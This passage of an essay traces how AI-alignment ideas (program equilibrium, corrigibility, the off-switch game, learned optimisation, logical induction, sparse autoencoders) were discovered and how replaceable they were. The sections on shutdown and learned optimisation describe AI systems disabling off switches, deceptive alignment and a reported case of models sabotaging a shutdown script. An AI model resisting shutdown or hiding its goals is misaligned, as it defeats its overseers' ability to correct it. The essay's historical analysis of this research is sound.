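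Tennenholtz (2004) named this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. He worked alone, and was motivated by the software agents people had begun to use on the internet, such as eBay's automatic bidders. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026) still credits him with introducing the setting.

He was at least the third person to describe the program. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had published it 16 years earlier, with a BASIC listing for the part that recognises copies. Just before his article went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had established the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also lists a 1998 work by Ariel Rubinstein that describes the program. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies these games, said from memory in an interview with Filan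 (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that he thought others had reinvented the setting about three times since roughly 1984.

Only Howard and McAfee clearly reached the same idea independently. Rubinstein may have drawn on earlier work. Tennenholtz mentions "Howard and Danielson" but refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's online article *Prisoner's Dilemma* for an overview. The article now discusses two Howards: Nigel Howard, who studied strategies that depend on the other player's strategy, and J. V. Howard, who wrote the 1988 paper. Tennenholtz could have meant either, and he may never have seen the earlier program.

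Several other people had closely related ideas. Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of players who can read each other's code. The argument that a rational player should cooperate with someone who reasons identically goes back at least to Anatol Rapoport in 1966. One entrant in Robert Axelrod's tournaments, where programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, submitted a program that tried to recognise a copy of itself from the first 56 moves.

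The versions are not fully interchangeable, because Tennenholtz also proved that in any game, programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit them to. His program plays its part in the chosen outcome if all the programs match, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one. Without him, economists would still have had the result for the prisoner's dilemma, but perhaps not the general theorem or the research that followed his paper. McAfee's unpublished article did not save Howard any time.

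McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each worked alone, so their idea is a clear example of one-person conceptual work that others duplicated. But it began in economics and the philosophy of rationality, and alignment researchers took it up later.

Their best-known contribution solved a problem Howard had pointed out. If someone adds a few spaces to a copy of the program, the two versions no longer match and both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. This definition means that two such programs will both cooperate if there is a proof that they will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and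 they cooperate even if their code looks quite different.

The six authors were extending earlier work, and they credit Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz, as well as Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved in an unpublished draft that the program cooperates with itself. The problem had been in print for 26 years, and at least one other group had tried a different solution, which often gave several answers or none. That makes the six authors' solution look harder to replace than the original program, though perhaps only because few people were interested in the problem.

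### Switching off a machine

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The four authors came from Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* announced the work as "a new problem area".

Suppose a system assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 2 to being shut down, and there is an even chance that someone presses the shutdown button. Its expected value is 6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of value, it gets 9, so it will disable the button. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. The system now gets 20 if it makes sure someone presses the button, compared with an expected 15 if it leaves this to chance, so it might behave alarmingly on purpose.

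Setting both values to 10 removes both incentives. But Soares and colleagues also wanted the system to ensure that any new systems it builds obey the button, and to pursue its task normally otherwise. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

Two well-known papers on related problems followed in 2016. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching them from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone switches the robot off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for fetching boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would prefer it to go out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning method already avoids this bias and that another needs only a small change to avoid it.

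*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) was not an independent discovery of corrigibility. It cites the earlier paper, *Corrigibility* (2015), and Stuart Armstrong co-wrote both. It also addresses a narrower problem, which Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classifies as one part of corrigibility.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues took a more distinctive approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to that person. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person knows the action's value, they will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. This result depends on the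 person's judgement. If they press the switch at random, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the robot does better to act immediately.

*The Off-Switch Game*, by four Berkeley researchers, describes its model as "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. It proposed a new answer to that published problem, but did not fully replace the earlier analysis, which had already considered uncertainty about goals and found it insufficient. For example, a system designed to learn what satisfies people might find that drugs do, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) later showed that programming errors can remove a robot's incentive to obey in models of this kind.

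So none of these papers is an independent duplicate, but people had long been aware of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing discussed controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself. Armstrong devised the method of making a system indifferent to shutdown, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lists his 2010 report on it. Robert Miles, who was not on the author list, suggested the word "corrigible" for an idea that MIRI researchers were already discussing.

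Six years passed between Omohundro's argument and the corrigibility paper. This gap is weak evidence that the idea was hard to reach, because if the chance of someone finding it were 10% a year, there would still be a 53% chance that nobody found it in six years.

The Berkeley group would probably have studied off switches soon anyway. It already had a general model of robots unsure of their objectives, and one of its members, Stuart Russell, was pointing out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. If so, the corrigibility paper may have sped up a formal treatment of the basic problem by only a few years. The paper's full list of requirements seems less likely to have appeared that soon, since the Berkeley model addressed only some of them.

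### Learned optimisation

When developers train a neural network, an automatic process searches for settings that make the network score well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what happens if the resulting network also searches for ways to achieve a goal. Its goal could differ from the one used in training. For example, if all the doors in a training maze are red, a system rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things. It will then ignore a blue door and head for a red object instead.

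"Risks from Learned Optimization" has five authors, and parts of it rename or reorganise older ideas. In a footnote, they say they hope to replace an earlier framework based on "optimization daemons". They also relate the problem they describe to the "reward-result gap", which Jan Leike and colleagues had described as the difference between the goal a system is trained on and the one its behaviour suggests. Other researchers had already trained networks to perform optimisation themselves.

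The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues the training goal only as a means to some other goal. This idea also had a close predecessor. Soares and colleagues had described a system that does what its programmers want until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and noted that Nick Bostrom had called this a "treacherous turn" in 2014. Hubinger and colleagues added an account of how ordinary training might produce such a system without anyone giving it the wrong goal. They also distinguished choosing the right training goal from making sure that the trained system adopts it, two tasks that people had often discussed together.

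In 2021 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues studied "goal misgeneralisation" by training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published more examples in 2022. Both groups built on the 2019 paper, so their work was not independent. But they defined the failure by how a system behaves, and it can occur whether or not a network searches for anything.

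This failure looks fairly easy to rediscover. Machine-learning researchers already knew that systems often fail when conditions change, and anyone who moved the coin could have seen the problem. Deceptive alignment looks harder to rediscover, because a system that successfully hides its goal doesn't produce an obvious failure for an engineer to notice. Someone would have had to think of it in advance, as Bostrom and Soares and colleagues partly had.

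Hubinger and colleagues also thank Leike, Shah, Armstrong, Paul Christiano and others for comments on drafts. These were some of the people most likely to have developed a similar theory, and after reading the drafts they could no longer do so independently.

### Logical induction and sparse autoencoders

Logical induction is the best candidate here for a concept that was discovered only once. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so a mathematical statement must have a probability of 0 or 1. But someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi might reasonably give each possible digit a 10% chance. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time.

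The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs bet on mathematical statements. Its central requirement is that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices failed to reflect a pattern that such a program could exploit, the program could keep betting on it and make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement, though theirs is far too slow to use in practice.

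Others had worked for decades on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements before "Logical Induction" proposed a method based on betting in 2016. Much of the groundwork already existed. Bruno de Finetti had connected probability with betting in the 1930s, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had based probability theory on betting games in a 2001 book. No independent version of the 2016 result seems to be known.

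If the main ingredients were available from 2001, the idea went undiscovered for 15 years. In the earlier mix of ideas with a 1% or 9% chance of discovery each year, that would raise the probability that this one has the lower rate from 50% to 78%. But it is hard to verify that only one group found an idea, and anyone close to the result after 2016 could read it rather than find it independently.

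Sparse autoencoders are a contrasting case, an experimental tool for a problem that many researchers could see. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, each ideally standing for one concept.

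In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders could separate the concepts mixed together in the neurons of small language models. A much larger team at Anthropic published similar findings the following month. The two projects ran in parallel but shared some groundwork. Anthropic researchers had analysed the problem of mixed neurons in 2022, and Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's coauthors, had published early results with sparse autoencoders in December 2022. The smaller team's work was valuable as confirmation, but its basic finding was very easy to replace, since the field would probably have had it about a month later anyway.

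### Comparing the cases

| Idea | Authors | Closest other version | Relationship | Gap | Was the problem visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that cooperates with its copies (1984) | 1 | Howard (1988) | Independent | 4 years | To a few theorists |
| Cooperation by proof (2014) | 6 | Slepnev's draft | Credited source | Unclear | Yes, since 1988 |
| Corrigibility (2014) | 4 | Off-switch game (2016) | Same problem, new approach | 2 years | Yes, in outline since 1951 |
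| Logical induction (2016) | 5 | None known | None | None | Yes, for decades |
| Learned optimisation (2019) | 5 | "Optimization daemons" | Partly a renaming | Earlier | Mainly within alignment |
| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | 5 | Anthropic (2023) | Parallel, with shared groundwork | About a month | Yes, widely |

The only clearly independent duplicate comes from two people who each worked alone, outside the alignment field. The alignment papers had four to six authors, close to the ordinary team size for safety papers at conferences. These cases do not suggest that smaller teams produce ideas that are harder to replace, but six ideas are too few to settle the question.

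One reason few alignment concepts were found independently may be that the community is small and its researchers know each other well, so a new idea can reach most potential rivals before anyone publishes it. Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on both cooperation by proof and corrigibility, Nate Soares on both corrigibility and logical induction, and Garrabrant on both logical induction and learned optimisation. The 2017 analysis of the off-switch game grew out of a workshop in a series linked to MIRI.

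These overlaps also mean the histories can't show what would have happened if MIRI had never existed. Another researcher might have published the idea in any one of these papers within a few years, but many of the researchers likely to do so worked with MIRI or learned from it. The group could have been much harder to replace than any single idea it produced, as Merton suggested of scientific geniuses.

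### Few researchers, but problems that developers would meet

There are good arguments both that other people would have produced these ideas soon and that they would have taken a long time. The argument for a long wait is that hardly anyone was looking for them, as adamShimi's 2021 account of the field suggested. Some people outside the field denied that there was a problem to study. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, cite the view that an AI system would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself.

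Others might have found these concepts soon without the small teams, because developers would have run into many of these problems as their systems improved. A company whose robots avoid going out in the rain, for example, has a commercial reason to find out why. This fits John Wentworth's guess that most famous discoveries would have been made soon anyway.

Soares and colleagues give a reason why practical experience might have come late. A simple program shuts down when told to, so the difficulty appears only once a system is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown button or deceiving the people who might press it. They thought researchers should understand the problem before building such systems. On this view, whether developers would have discovered corrigibility in time matters more than whether they would have discovered it eventually.

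Shutdown resistance gives a rough idea of how long it might have taken others to find corrigibility independently. In 2025, 11 years after the corrigibility paper, Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. The researchers already knew the theory and were looking for this behaviour, but similar incidents would probably have drawn attention to the problem even if nobody had written about it.

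Suppose that without the paper, the chance of someone else finding the idea had been 3% a year until 2025 and 50% a year afterwards. The expected wait from 2014 is then about 11 years, compared with 33 if the chance had stayed at 3%. If the problem was already obvious enough that the chance was 20% a year before 2025, the expected wait is about five years. These rates are guesses, but the example shows how practical experience limits the time a paper can save, however few people were working on its subject beforehand.

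That limit is weaker for problems that are hard to notice. Developers can hardly miss a robot that refuses to go outside, but they could use a deceptively aligned system for years without realising it. The limit is also weaker for logical induction, because an AI company can build useful products without a theory of mathematical uncertainty. For both ideas, it matters much more how many people would have thought about the question without a practical prompt.

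### AI systems as rediscoverers

AI systems could also have rediscovered some of these ideas, and they are becoming much better at the parts of research that people can check. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person 27 hours. METR also found that models were improving on work that is harder to score.

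Much of the mathematics in these papers can be checked. Once someone has proposed that programs should read each other's code, a proof of only a few lines shows that copies can cooperate. Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their results on cooperation by proof. The main theorem in the off-switch game closely resembles a standard result about the value of information. A current model could probably reproduce these proofs quickly if someone described the setting and asked the right question.

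The choice of question is harder to check. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour required, so nobody could have confirmed that their list of requirements was correct. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by its internal workings, while later work defined goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. Both definitions are useful, and no calculation shows which one researchers should adopt. In logical induction, choosing the rule about trading profits took judgement, but proving that an algorithm can satisfy it is a well-defined mathematical task.

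AI may make conceptual work on well-known problems much easier to replace while leaving work on overlooked questions almost as hard to replace as before, because faster answers don't help until someone asks the question. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone poses a question and, once it is posed, a 20% chance each year that someone answers it. The expected wait is 50 years for the question and another five for the answer. If AI systems could answer it almost immediately, the total would fall only from 55 years to 50. For a question with a 50% chance of being posed each year, the same improvement would cut the total from seven years to two.

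AI systems can also suggest questions with little effort. If 1,000 agents each proposed 100 new problems or definitions, one person spending ten minutes on each proposal would need more than eight working years to pick out the good ones. The speed of this kind of research would then depend on how well AI systems can both generate and judge proposals. Carlsmith's account of conceptual work implies that developers can't easily test whether a model judges such work well.

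There seems to be little direct evidence yet on whether AI systems can choose important new alignment problems. The Claude Sonnet 5 experiment started from known failures. Asking a current model to invent corrigibility would not help much, since the idea is almost certainly in its training data.

A better test would use a model trained only on text from before 2014. Researchers could ask it what might go wrong with very capable AI systems, then have people who don't know the purpose of the test compare its answers with the requirements in the corrigibility paper. The prompt should not mention switching machines off, because noticing that this could be difficult is a large part of the paper's contribution.
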